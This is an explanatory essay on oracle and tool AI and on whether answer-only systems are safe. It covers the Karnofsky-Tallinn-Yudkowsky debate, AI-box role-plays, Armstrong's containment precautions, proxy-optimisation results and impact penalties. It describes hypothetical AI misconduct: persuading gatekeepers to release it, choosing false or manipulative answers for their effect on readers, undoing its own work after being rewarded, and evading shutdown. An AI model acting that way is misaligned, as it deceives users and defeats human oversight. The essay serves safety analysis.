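# Oracle AI and tool AI: what selects the answers, and whether giving only answers makes a system safe

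## What is an answer-only AI, and why was it expected to be safe?

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that only answers questions. It affects the outside world only through the people who read its answers. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum where much of the early debate took place, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A tool AI is a similar system that works out a set of options and displays them, leaving the user to pick one or ignore them all. GreaterWrong's *Tool AI* credits that term to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Both proposals rest on the hope that a machine much better than people at working things out would be far less dangerous if it left all action to them.

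A route planner and a self-driving car show the difference that giving only answers is supposed to make. When someone asks the planner for the way to the airport, it compares some routes by travel time and shows the best one on a map. The car may run the same comparison, but it then drives the route. The car is an agent, meaning a system that chooses and carries out actions to bring about some outcome. The planner has an answer-only design, meaning that it affects the world only through the answers it shows to people.

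The objective is the measure that a system, or the process that trains it, uses to rank possible answers. For both machines, it is minutes of travel. A side effect is something that results from giving or following an answer but isn't measured by the objective. If the quickest route passes a primary school at half past eight, the extra traffic outside the school is a side effect, whether a computer or a person is driving. The planner's advantage is that a human driver might see the children and take another route.

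### Karnofsky's proposal

Karnofsky first argued for such a system in 2011, in conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. This small research group feared that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as capable as people in every area, would bring catastrophe unless its designers first worked out how to give it the right goals, which the Institute called making it "Friendly". Karnofsky doubted that this work would matter. In a phone call transcribed at the start of Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), he pointed out that anyone able to build a computer that calculates the results of different actions could have it only report those results.

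Over six weeks of email he explained the idea in more detail, using Google Maps as his model. You enter a destination, and the program gives you directions and a map that shows where they lead. You can add constraints if you dislike the result, but the program does not drive your car. He thought such a system could still be powerful. Once people understood arithmetic well enough to program it, computers overtook human calculators almost immediately, without rewriting their own code. He thought that a good enough understanding of how to turn data into predictions could let computers overtake human forecasters in the same way.

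In May 2012 Karnofsky made tool AI the basis of one of his main objections to the Singularity Institute in an essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The relevant part, which also circulated separately as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, contains the clearest statement of what a tool is. Agents and tools both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing set of data D. An agent then executes A. A tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions score well. A programmer who can write the calculation as a separate step can use it to build either an agent or a tool.

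A tool AI calculates what would maximise P but is not programmed to maximise it, and Karnofsky thought it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" anything. A tool can still misinterpret the question or score the options badly, and so rank a poor option first. But it has no incentive to trick the user into accepting that option, because no quantity inside it increases when the user accepts it.

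The case relies heavily on examples from ordinary software. Karnofsky argued that Google Search, chess programs and IBM's quiz-playing system Watson can all be seen as tools. Watson gave its own answers on *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its top candidates with a score beside each. If nearly all software written so far can run as a tool, then it is reasonable to assume at first that AGI can too, and anyone who thinks AGI must be an agent should explain why. Critics also worried that a system that needed more information would start acting in the world to get it. Karnofsky replied that a tool would treat its data as fixed, except perhaps for a few pre-approved ways of fetching more, and would display a suggestion if further data would help.

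He was less sure about the step that the rest of his argument depends on. It seemed to him "intuitively", though he was "not highly confident", that intelligence always involves scoring possible actions before carrying any of them out, so a programmer could separate the two. He acknowledged that this might not be possible on some paths to AGI, such as copying and augmenting a human mind without understanding how it works.

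In the emails, he called a tool AGI "an enormously dangerous entity", because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, and a greedy owner would want superweapons. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user, especially one who let other people check his actions. The proposal therefore attributes the danger to the owner, which is still a large claim because it implies that the machine adds no danger of its own.

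Tallinn did not accept this. He worried partly about the computing itself. If somebody asks a powerful oracle a really hard question, such as whether P equals NP (an open problem about which puzzles computers can solve quickly), he wanted to know what guarantees that it will not take over the planet's matter to use as extra hardware. He also suspected that oracles have implicit goals, such as maximizing the probability that the answer is true, and he included "manipulative answers" among the side effects that a tool would have to avoid.

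Karnofsky replied that people can consider an action without taking it, and that a prediction is only a calculation on data. This is a decent response to the worry about acquiring hardware, since a program with no instruction to do that has no obvious way to do it. It is a much weaker response to the worry about manipulative answers, because answers are meant to leave the computer.

At the end of the exchange, Tallinn gave Karnofsky's whole scenario a probability below 10%, and probably below 1% once he had weighed further evidence. As Tallinn described it, the scenario had three conditions: the first AGI is a tool, its predictions have no side effects, and nobody uses it to build another kind of AGI. Only the second condition is about whether a tool is safe. The others are about what people will build and in what order, and Karnofsky was probably right that much of the remaining disagreement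 came down to intuitions about how people would behave.

### An oracle in a box

In 2011 Karnofsky described his program as "a form of Oracle", but by 2012 he was distinguishing tools from oracles. He had come across two ideas of an oracle in the Institute's discussions and thought that a tool matched neither. In the first, the machine has goals at odds with human ones, and people lock it up and try to extract useful work from it. In the second, its designers have given it a goal of answering helpfully, and he guessed that this goal would be about as hard to write down as Friendliness itself.

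The distinction matters because safety depends on something different in each case. An AI kept prisoner is safe only while it stays confined. An AI with the goal of being helpful is only as safe as the wording of that goal. Karnofsky's tool does not need to be confined, since nothing in it would gain from getting out, and it has no goal that could be badly worded. If he was right, worries about bribes, pleading and slanted answers do not arise.

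The main study of confined oracles is *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012). It defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, reviews ways people might control one, and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. Karnofsky objected that the paper assumes an oracle is an agent in a box. The objection is fair, but it does not affect the paper's conclusions about systems that are agents in boxes. Stuart Armstrong's shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs but "not particularly safe".

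An answer-only AI was expected to be safer partly because it has no manipulators or factory, which rules out many ways of doing damage. Armstrong also argues that a safe oracle should be easier to specify than a safe AI that acts freely. If libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups each set out to build a freely acting AI that they would consider safe, each group would have to put most of its own values into the machine, and no two machines would match. He thinks the same groups would agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. Values take a lot of describing, so a specification that can leave them out should be much shorter and much easier for designers to get right.

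This works well for confinement and plain factual accuracy, but less well for questions that have many accurate answers. A libertarian and a communist could agree that every sentence in an oracle's report on a new tax is true and still disagree about which consequences the report should have mentioned. Armstrong's paper is ambivalent on this point. It describes the problem of writing an explicit utility function (a formula that scores outcomes by how desirable they are) for an oracle as "not much simpler" than for an AI that acts freely.

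Most arguments that oracles are unsafe concern the people outside the box. A clever enough system could persuade them to give it a little more access by offering an end to poverty or disease. It could give them brilliant technology with a hidden flaw, or become so useful that nobody dares to switch it off. Armstrong cites a set of role-plays as evidence that an AI could get out of its box by argument alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known researcher, played the AI, and other people played gatekeepers who would earn ten dollars for keeping him in. He persuaded three out of five to let him out. Five games with ten dollars at stake are weak evidence about what would happen in a guarded laboratory, but they are evidence against the claim that people would never open the box.

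Armstrong goes on to list precautions that can sit on top of the box:

- Restrict the oracle's replies to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which slows down any attempt at persuasion.
- Wipe its memory after each run, so that plans cannot build up over time.
- Put the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate, since a lie would work only if they all hit on the same one.
- Check a random sample of answers, choosing which ones to check only after the oracle has given them.

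He found the exercise "generally discouraging". For example, restricting an oracle to a few words does not stop it from using those words to steer people.

### Three things that "tool" can mean

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts advanced AI into four types: oracles, which answer questions; genies, which fulfil wishes; sovereigns, which have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world; and tools. Tallinn had already passed the first three on to Karnofsky from the unfinished manuscript. For example, an oracle tells you the quickest way to the airport, a genie drives you there and waits for the next order, and a sovereign runs the city's roads as it judges best. These three differ in how much the machine does on its own. Karnofsky's point about tools concerned what goes on inside the machine, so tools can't simply be added to that scale as the type that does least.

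The phrase "a tool, not an agent" can mean at least three things. It may mean that a person carries out the plan. It may mean that the system has no objective about the world, for example because it ranks answers by their accuracy and not by how things turn out. Or it may mean that the system compares possible answers without taking into account the effects of showing each one.

An AI that can only give answers can still favor a false one if it selects answers by their effect on the reader. Suppose a company builds a route adviser that can only display one sentence on a screen, and it ranks the candidate sentences by how soon the reader is likely to arrive. The main road takes 30 minutes and the back road takes 28. If the screen shows "the back road saves two minutes", 30% of drivers take the back road, and the average journey is 29.4 minutes. If it shows "the main road is closed", which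 is false, 95% take the back road and the average drops to 28.1 minutes, so the adviser ranks the false sentence higher.

A person does the driving, so this adviser is a tool in the most common sense. Yet its objective is arrival times, which are facts about the world, and its search works by predicting how each sentence will affect the reader. Nobody instructed the program to lie, and it has no feelings about closed roads or wish to escape.

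Karnofsky's tool would not do this, because it scores *routes* and then shows the scores by a fixed rule, never comparing one sentence with another. A comment under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* points out that a function that predicts the results of an action could estimate either what happens if people carry out the action or what happens if this computation outputs the action. Only the second estimate brings the program's influence on its readers into the ranking, which makes the route adviser's trick available even to a program that only displays things. In his description, Karnofsky does not specify which of the two the function estimates.

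Some cases are mixed. A traffic forecaster might have accuracy, not clear roads, as its only objective, while people do all the driving. But if most of the city reads its forecasts, they can be accurate only if it models how readers' responses will change the traffic.

### Does answering questions already take an agent?

One argument holds that none of these distinctions can help, because every oracle is really an agent. Its usual source is Yudkowsky (2008), *Dreams of Friendliness*, which responds to the claim that an AI that only answers questions would not need any goals. Yudkowsky says it would need them to decide how to think. Good answers to hard questions are a tiny fraction of all possible strings of words. To find one, the system has to plan what to learn, condense what it observes, search the possible responses and, on his picture of how such a machine comes about, improve its own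 code. People overlook this work because answering feels effortless. When somebody asks you the time and you say "7:30", you do not notice a goal, but you had to buy a watch and learn to read it. Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* argues more briefly that few of the things a system could believe are correct, so something must select the correct ones, and that whatever selects them is an optimisation process with correct belief as its goal.

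Some criterion has to select any system's output, and even Google Maps has to rank routes. But this doesn't mean that the system pursues an outcome in the world. A program that sorts twenty numbers picks one arrangement out of about 2.4 billion billion without pursuing any outcome in the world. In *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, a member of an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter made a similar point about Google Maps, saying that it could be described as having the goal of arranging the pixels on the screen to represent the shortest route, while being "hugely 'indifferent'" to everything else.

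Yudkowsky could answer that sorting follows a fixed procedure, whereas nobody has a procedure for curing cancer. A system that must work out what to find out, and how much computing to spend on it, has subgoals that involve the outside world. This is the stronger half of his argument. It applies to an oracle that gathers its own data or rewrites its own code, but much less to a program that works through a fixed set of data and halts. Neither he nor Karnofsky could settle in the abstract whether such a program could be capable enough to be useful.

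The post's second argument concerns telling an oracle to affect the world only through its answers. Yudkowsky considers the crudest version, in which any other effect scores minus infinity. Because a spinning hard drive pulls very slightly on everything around it, every option has some forbidden effect and gets the same score, so the oracle can't rank them. He admits the proposal is silly. The sensible repair is to specify which effects count, but the designer must then define them "the way the programmers meant them" for a machine that may not categorize the world as people do.

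Yudkowsky called building an oracle a big, nontrivial problem, but he did not conclude that it was impossible. People tend to take a stronger claim from the post. When a commenter under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* attributed to the Institute the view that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent, Yudkowsky said that he did not believe it, and that he did not completely deny a difference in safety either. He objected that getting the mathematics right is not much easier for a tool, even though the word sounds safer. The argument from 2008 shows that an oracle must have an objective, in the minimal sense of something that ranks answers. Whether the objective is about the world, and whether the search weighs the effects of its own output, depend on how people build the oracle.

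### Acting on an answer and reading one

Even an answer-only system that works exactly as its designers describe can do damage in two ways. One is harm from acting on an answer, which happens when someone carries out what the answer recommends. Karnofsky's greedy owner with his superweapons and Armstrong's technology with the hidden flaw are both examples. Another commenter under Karnofsky's essay raised the possibility that people may follow a large, complicated plan for something important without understanding why they are doing each part. Such a plan is harder to check than driving directions, which can be compared with the road.

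Harm from reading an answer is damage caused by what the answer leads its reader to believe, feel or do, whether or not it recommends anything. For example, savers who read a forecast that their bank will fail may withdraw their money, and the withdrawals may make the bank fail, even though the forecast didn't advise anyone to do anything. Tallinn's manipulative answers could cause this kind of harm, as could the arguments a boxed AI might use to persuade people to release it.

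In Karnofsky's proposal, a person decides whether to act on the AI's calculation. This is a real safeguard against a bad recommendation, because the person can ask for other options, check the plan with an expert, or do nothing. It is a weaker safeguard against harm caused by reading the answer, because the person has to take the answer in before judging it. The drivers who saw "the main road is closed" were free to choose either road, and nearly all of them chose the back one.

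## What selects the answer, and what can the selection leave out?

### Karnofsky's program, line by line

Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no aims depends on how he imagined its code. In May 2011 he sketched that code for Tallinn in a few lines of pseudocode, a mix of English and programming notation. People at the Singularity Institute kept telling him that a program that only reports could have hidden goals, and he wanted someone to point to the line that would cause the problem.

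The program in Karnofsky and Tallinn works like this:

1. It reads the user's request and builds a utility function from it. If the request is to reach the airport quickly, shorter journeys get higher scores.
2. It takes an action from a list of all possible actions and predicts the outcome from a fixed set of data.
3. It scores that outcome. If the score beats the best one so far, it keeps the action, and either way it goes on to the next.
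4. At the end of the list, it reports the action with the highest score.

Let P(*a*, D) be the outcome that the program predicts for action *a* from data D, and let U be the utility function. The program finds the *a* that maximizes U(P(*a*, D)) and passes it to a reporting function.

Karnofsky expected the first function to understand a request as well as a person does. The prediction function would copy the way people turn data into predictions, but run on far better hardware. The reporting function would resemble the Google Maps screen, breaking the winning action into steps and showing what to expect at different times and under different assumptions. He thought only the prediction function had to do anything that people and computers of the day could not.

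In the first step, the user's request explicitly becomes the objective by which the program ranks actions. The ranking then ignores anything that the user didn't mention and the program didn't infer. In the airport example, the traffic outside the primary school is excluded before the program considers any route. Karnofsky could fairly say that this objective belongs to the user and that the program builds a new one for each request. Neither point changes which action ranks first, though together they are a good reason to doubt that the program would scheme from one question to the next.

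The other lines involve choices too. The third step keeps the highest-scoring action, however small the margin, so an action that scores 100.1 beats one that scores 100 even if the second is much better in every way that U ignores. When Karnofsky asked Tallinn which function worried him, Tallinn named the prediction function, and he later called it "a rug" for sweeping all the potential problems under. Karnofsky's answer, that a prediction is only a calculation on data, holds up fairly well for this function. The last line turned out to be harder to defend, although it looks the most harmless.

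### Four parts that nobody had explained

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, allowed that the design might be the right one, but objected that the pseudocode leaves four parts "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they work. The program has to understand what the user wants, model the world well enough to predict the results of actions, find a good plan without trying every plan, and explain the plan to the user. An agent needs most of the same parts, so he expected tools and agents to look much more alike on the inside than on the outside, and to need designers with the same skills.

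The pseudocode avoids the problem of how to search for a plan by going through every possible action, which no real program can do. Even Google Maps does not check every route. Yudkowsky said he would build it with A*, a standard method that uses estimates of the remaining distance to decide which paths to explore first. A faster version, weighted A*, guarantees only that the route's travel time is within a known multiple of the best. If the multiple is 1.2 and the best route takes 30 minutes, the program may return any route of up to 36 minutes. Whether it returns the one that passes the school can depend on details of the search that nobody chose with the school in mind.

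Harder problems make this gap wider. Anyone can predict exactly how a given series of turns will change a Rubik's Cube. Yet according to Yudkowsky's reply, mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. Even with perfect prediction of each action, somebody still had to work out which actions were worth considering. He concluded that an oracle able to beat humanity at such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own code. Its answers would then depend partly on the utility function and partly on which solutions its search could easily produce.

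This is a strong criticism of the pseudocode as a plan for a working machine and of the idea that human prediction on fast hardware would be enough. But it doesn't show that the search would have aims of its own.

Yudkowsky's point about the reporting function weakens Karnofsky's case more. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations, which nobody can read. If an oracle proposes a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, people may be unable to confirm even that the protein folds into the right shape. After taking a dozen such answers on faith, users will want the designers to require that plans be understandable.

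The program then needs a measure of understanding, and an obvious one is how closely the user's beliefs match the facts after reading the explanation. The program has to model the user, predict what each possible explanation would lead the user to believe, and pick the one with the best result. The designers only wanted to keep the user well informed, but they have built a program that searches for the sentences with the right effect on a person's mind. The route adviser's false report that the main road was closed came from the same kind of search.

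Even a plain list of consequences requires choices, because any action has more consequences than a user could finish reading. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A report on the plans will mention the music only if something in the program marks music as worth mentioning. People who ask what a plan will affect want to know about the effects they would care about. The designers of an oracle hoped to avoid describing human values to it, but the reporting step seems to need at least a rough description of them.

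Yudkowsky wrote that "Just make suggestions" is "just more English". He offered to show a neutral judge how the mathematics of any sufficiently precise design would go wrong. This is a challenge rather than a proof, because it covers designs that nobody has written yet. He also admitted that he had not made much progress in specifying what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion. This is a large gap in his argument, because human approval is the main advantage that Karnofsky claimed for a tool.

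Karnofsky answered the challenge in the comments under the reply, starting from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. His program would calculate the policy that AIXI ranks highest, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but would have no procedure for carrying it out. The printing and the answering would each follow a fixed algorithm "not driven by a utility function". The fixed printing rule directly addresses the worry about explanations. People would study the output and adjust the program until the policy looked safe.

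Yudkowsky replied that nobody could write such a rule for AIXI. AIXI makes its predictions by combining a huge number of programs that have nothing in common except that they forecast the next sensory input. One might represent the world as atoms and another as something no person would recognise. The plans come out as raw motor signals, so a printing rule would have nothing to translate. For other kinds of machine, he thought it conceivable but hard to translate plans without reasoning about what the listener will understand.

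Karnofsky answered that programmers deal with this problem all the time. He wouldn't understand the inner calculations of Google Maps, but he can follow its reasoning from the map on the screen. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict people's film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to find out why it recommended a given film. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways of finding out, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had checked.

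### The cheapest way to be rid of a disease

The best-known example of a tool giving a terrible answer came from LessWrong user Viliam_Bur, in the discussion of Karnofsky's essay. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that the patient will die soon and that this forecast is 99.999% reliable. In the published version, the forecast comes true because the patient reads it and dies by suicide. The answer gets a perfect score because it eliminates the disease at no cost.

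Another commenter objected that if the patient's death counts as getting rid of the disease, the tool was wrong to say that the patient would not get rid of it. Viliam_Bur replied that the designers might have asked only for an answer that is technically correct and cheap compared with other correct answers. The objection shows that the example mixes two objectives, one about whether the forecast is right and one about what happens to the patient.

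It helps to separate them. Here are four answers that such a tool could give, with invented numbers. The designers wanted A.

| Answer | Chance that the forecast proves right | Cost | Chance that the patient gets well | Patient's rating that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Take the standard treatment and you will recover." | 80% | 2,000 | 80% | 5 out of 10 |
| B. "You will die soon." | 99% | 0 | Almost none: the patient is lost | 0 out of 10 |
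| C. "This cheap remedy always works." | The claim is false | 100 | 85% | 8 out of 10 |
| D. "You are fine." | The claim is false | 0 | 10% | 9 out of 10 |

C's recovery rate depends on the lie. Suppose patients who believe C is certain to cure them take every dose, but only 60% of patients who hear the truth recover, because they often stop taking it.

If the objective is accuracy, the program picks B, because 99% is higher than 80%. It also picks B if the designers rule out false claims and ask for the remaining answer that takes the least work to produce. If the objective is the patient's recovery, the program picks C, because 85% is higher than 80%. If the objective is the patient's satisfaction that day, it picks D. A designer might reasonably choose any of these criteria, but none of them selects A.

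In his reply, Yudkowsky sorts the possible failures in the same way. A preference for accurate predictions leads to answers like B. A preference for good outcomes can favour a false prediction if believing it leads people to a good outcome. A preference for happy users would push the program towards persuading people to take drugs.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they may seem. If C cured only 75% of patients, the recovery objective would pick A. With the original numbers, a designer could also get A by ruling out false claims and then ranking the rest by recovery. This repair was easy to find because the table already has a column for everything that matters, whereas the designers of a real system have to work out for themselves what the columns should be.

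B and D recommend nothing, so the harm comes from reading them. C misleads its reader too, but it also does harm when patients act on it, since some will take the cheap remedy and stay ill when the standard treatment would have cured them.

### Choosing the answer separately from the words

B, C and D beat A only because the program accounts for the patient's reaction to each sentence. One participant in the 2012 discussion objected that such a program is already closer to an agent. A tool would normally choose its answer first and decide separately how to present it, so nothing would adjust the wording to make the statement come true. Karnofsky's fixed printing step is a version of the same idea.

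Under this design the program compares treatments rather than sentences. The standard treatment costs 2,000 and cures 80% of patients. The cheap remedy costs 100 and actually cures 60%. Doing nothing costs nothing, and 10% recover. The program ranks these options and prints the true figures by a fixed rule, so it cannot print the false claims in C and D. B is no longer on the list because it was never a treatment.

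The separation removes the harm that comes from selecting words for their effect, which is an important part of the harm from reading an answer. But an honest forecast that a bank will fail can still start a run on the bank, even when a fixed rule prints it. The separation also doesn't prevent harm from acting on an answer. A patient who asks for the cheapest option will see "do nothing" at the top of the list, and some patients will follow that advice, although the screen shows the 10% beside it. If the cheap remedy also damages the liver ten years later, and neither the utility function nor the display includes the liver, the patient gets no warning.

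A stronger claim in the same discussion was that somebody would have to program this kind of manipulation on purpose. On this view, the natural design searches for the most accurate prediction without accounting for the effects of giving it. A system that did account for those effects would need a powerful predictor as one of its parts, and an engineer who had built the predictor could use it without building the rest.

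The table partly supports this claim. Suppose the program scores "you will die soon" as if the patient will never read it and will take the standard treatment. Since 80% of those patients recover, the forecast can be right at most 20% of the time, so A scores higher on accuracy. If the claim is correct, scoring forecasts this way removes the harm from reading ones like B, which a program selects because announcing them makes them true. It wouldn't help when the program compares possible sentences by an objective like recovery or satisfaction, because those objectives measure effects on the patient. It also wouldn't prevent harm from acting on bad advice.

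Another participant doubted that anybody would need to program the behaviour in. A general-purpose predictor has plenty of data about its own past behaviour and could treat it as one more fact about the world. The person who had made the original claim agreed that this depends on the design, and said they couldn't say much more without looking at particular algorithms. Both seem to have been right. Intelligence doesn't automatically produce the behaviour, but a program may still develop it without being instructed to.

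Viliam_Bur compared the tool to a calculator, which gives 4 for 2 + 2 regardless of how that answer affects the reader. He meant that a program does not begin to take into account things its designers left out. But the comparison also supports the other side, because a calculator that takes no account of its reader cannot choose an answer for its effect on the reader. The disease example needs a program that predicts how the patient will react but whose objective leaves out the patient's welfare.

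### What a search does with the variables left out

A program that prints by a fixed rule still has to rank actions by some utility function, which may cover only a few of the things that people care about. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) describes the general problem using a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them. He writes that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad for them.

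A self-driving car whose only objective is to reach the airport as fast as possible would drive as fast as the engine and the road allow, because extra speed always saves time and the objective has no penalty for danger. An answer-only planner with the same objective would recommend the same speed to a human driver.

Russell's claim is about what *often* happens. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that the claim is not obviously true. It is likely to hold when maximising one variable pushes others to values that would not normally occur, as it does with the car's speed. It might not hold when the variables only need to reach plausible values. For example, if ordinary driving takes 30 minutes and the user asks for any route that takes less than 45, no variable has to take an extreme value.

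Designers who know all this will still leave things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's objective to a contract. Real contracts don't cover every circumstance that could arise, partly because nobody can observe some circumstances and partly because nobody could prove others to a court. In the disease example, hospital records would show the designers the cost of treatment and the number of recoveries, but probably not whether patients still believed their doctors afterwards.

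*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of how much harm such omissions can do. In the model, people care about L attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. Resources are limited, so past a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot receives a proxy, a utility function that depends on only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible. Every attribute also has a lowest possible value.

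Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four values. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a cap that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

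Suppose the system starts with invented values of 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement, 7 for diversity and 7 for well-being. The squares add up to 100, the proxy is 2 and true utility is 16. As the system moves resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, all four attributes reach 5. The proxy is now 10 and true utility is 20, its maximum. But the proxy can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at 0. The proxy has then risen to 14.1, while true utility has fallen to 14.1, below its starting value.

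Early in this process, the designers would see the proxy rise and correctly think that things were improving. They would not be able to tell from the proxy when things stopped improving.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two main long-run results. The simpler one is that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This isn't always a disaster, because the floor might be tolerable.

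The other result is that a robot that fully optimises the proxy will bring true utility down to or below any chosen level, however low, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This is true of every proxy that leaves out at least one attribute and always rises with the attributes it includes. The result holds if and only if, for every level of utility, the possible states of the world that are at least that good form a compact set, which here means a closed set of limited size. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or worse than the chosen level.

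The condition fails in a world with only two attributes, which always trade one for one and which people always value equally. The states that are both possible and good form an endless strip, so a robot could sacrifice one attribute for the other forever without changing the total. The condition tends to hold when people benefit less and less from each extra unit of something, or have to give up more and more of other things to get it. Both seem common. For example, saving ten minutes on the way to the airport is worth more than saving ten seconds, and those last ten seconds may be the most dangerous to save.

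Even when omitted attributes compete with the ones in the proxy, the damage can be limited. In the recommendation example, true utility stops falling at 14.1 because pushing diversity below zero would use up room under the limit instead of freeing it. Losses can be unlimited only if an omitted attribute can keep falling and its decline keeps freeing room to increase other attributes.

The model describes a robot that changes the world directly, so it needs some adjustment to apply to a system that only gives answers. Karnofsky's program scores the predicted results of actions and keeps the best. If those results meet the conditions of the theorem, its top-ranked plan could be as bad as anything the robot would do, but only if somebody carries it out. The theorem therefore mainly concerns harm from acting on an answer. It is much less relevant to an oracle that checks mathematical proofs and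 ranks its answers by correctness alone, since a correct verdict on a proof does not use up safety, health or anything else that people want.

The theorem also does not specify what the bad plan would look like. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a powerful search may find a solution that meets the stated criteria in a way its designers neither expected nor intended. In one of his examples, researchers had a program evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without a capacitor, which such circuits normally need. The program found a circuit that worked, although the researchers at first thought it should not. The circuit was using the tracks on its circuit board as a radio antenna to pick up signals from nearby computers.

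Nobody had ruled out building a radio, because nobody had thought of it. A route planner is unlikely to produce this kind of surprise, since it searches only through roads and its designers know roughly what can go wrong on a road. Karnofsky's program searches through all possible actions, including plans its designers never imagined when they decided what the utility function could safely leave out.

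## Can the missing side effects be written in, or caught by the user?

The most direct way to repair an objective that leaves something out is to add what's missing. If the route planner ignores the traffic outside the school, its designers can add a penalty for passing a school in the morning. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) applies this repair to an AI that has to cure one person's cancer. Killing the patient also gets rid of the cancer, so the designers add "and don't kill anyone". A more powerful AI has more ways to reach its goal, so next they forbid it to imprison people, and then to make them less happy or less free. The list has to grow with the AI's power, and it always covers only the harms that somebody has thought of.

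A list of side effects can be good enough when the designers already know what tends to go wrong. Most of what can go wrong with a route happens on a road, and people have long experience with roads. But nobody designing an oscillator would have thought to forbid it from working as a radio. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the chance of a specified harm too much, but someone still has to specify the harm.

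### One penalty for every side effect

Armstrong and Levinstein's alternative is to penalise change in general, so that designers don't have to say which changes would be bad. The AI maximises

U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R measures how much the AI changes the world, and μ sets how heavily that change counts. They want u to have a ceiling that the AI can approach without much trouble. Otherwise a large enough gain in u could pay for any amount of R.

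To calculate R, the designers need a baseline world to compare with and a measure of distance from it. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which nobody managed to turn the AI on. For an oracle, this is roughly the world in which the question went unanswered.

Distance is harder to define, because any action leaves some atoms in different places. The first suggestion is to describe the world by billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI estimates how likely each combination of values is with the AI on and with it off, and R is the largest gap between the two estimates. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, and the meal happens to swing a close election. R stays small, because the AI could not have foreseen the result. If the AI took over the planet, some of those variables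 would almost certainly shift predictably, which would make R large.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed that the choice of baseline can itself create bad behaviour, using simulated robots in tiny grid worlds.

| Baseline | What the penalty compares the present with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the AI began | The AI stops changes that other people are making |
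| Inaction | The world if the AI had never acted | The AI undoes its own work after collecting the reward |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the AI had skipped only its latest action | The AI overlooks delayed damage, unless it also simulates what happens next |

In one grid world, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. A robot with the starting-state baseline takes the sushi off the belt, because once the customer eats it, the starting state can't be restored. In another grid world, the robot earns a reward for saving a vase that would otherwise break at the end of the belt. With the inaction baseline, the unbroken vase counts as a difference from what would have happened without the robot. So the robot takes the vase off, collects its reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to break.

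Krakovna and colleagues measure distance by what the AI can no longer reach. Let s be the state that the AI's action leads to and s′ the baseline state. In the simplest version, reach(s, x) is 1 if the AI could still get from s to state x, and 0 if it couldn't. The relative reachability penalty is the average of max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0) over all possible states x. Suppose a room has ten possible arrangements, and all ten remain reachable if the robot does nothing. Pushing a box into a corner, where it sticks, leaves four within reach, so the penalty is 0.6. Pushing the box sideways leaves nine, so the penalty is 0.1. An older measure depends only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline, so the penalty is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred.

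*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaces the states with goals. In its method, called attainable utility preservation, designers give the AI a set of auxiliary goals, and the penalty measures how much an action changes the AI's ability to achieve them. If Qᵢ(a) is the best total score the AI could expect on goal *i* after action *a*, the penalty is the sum of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)| over all the goals. Suppose the AI could score 10 on each of three auxiliary goals if it first did nothing. An action that changes these scores to 10, 4 and 13 has a penalty of 0 + 6 + 3 = 9. The AI divides this by the original total of 30, multiplies the result by a weight λ, and subtracts it from the reward for the task.

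The penalty counts gains in what the AI can achieve as well as losses. If it counted only losses, an AI that expected people to switch it off could hide from them without penalty, because staying on only increases what it can achieve.

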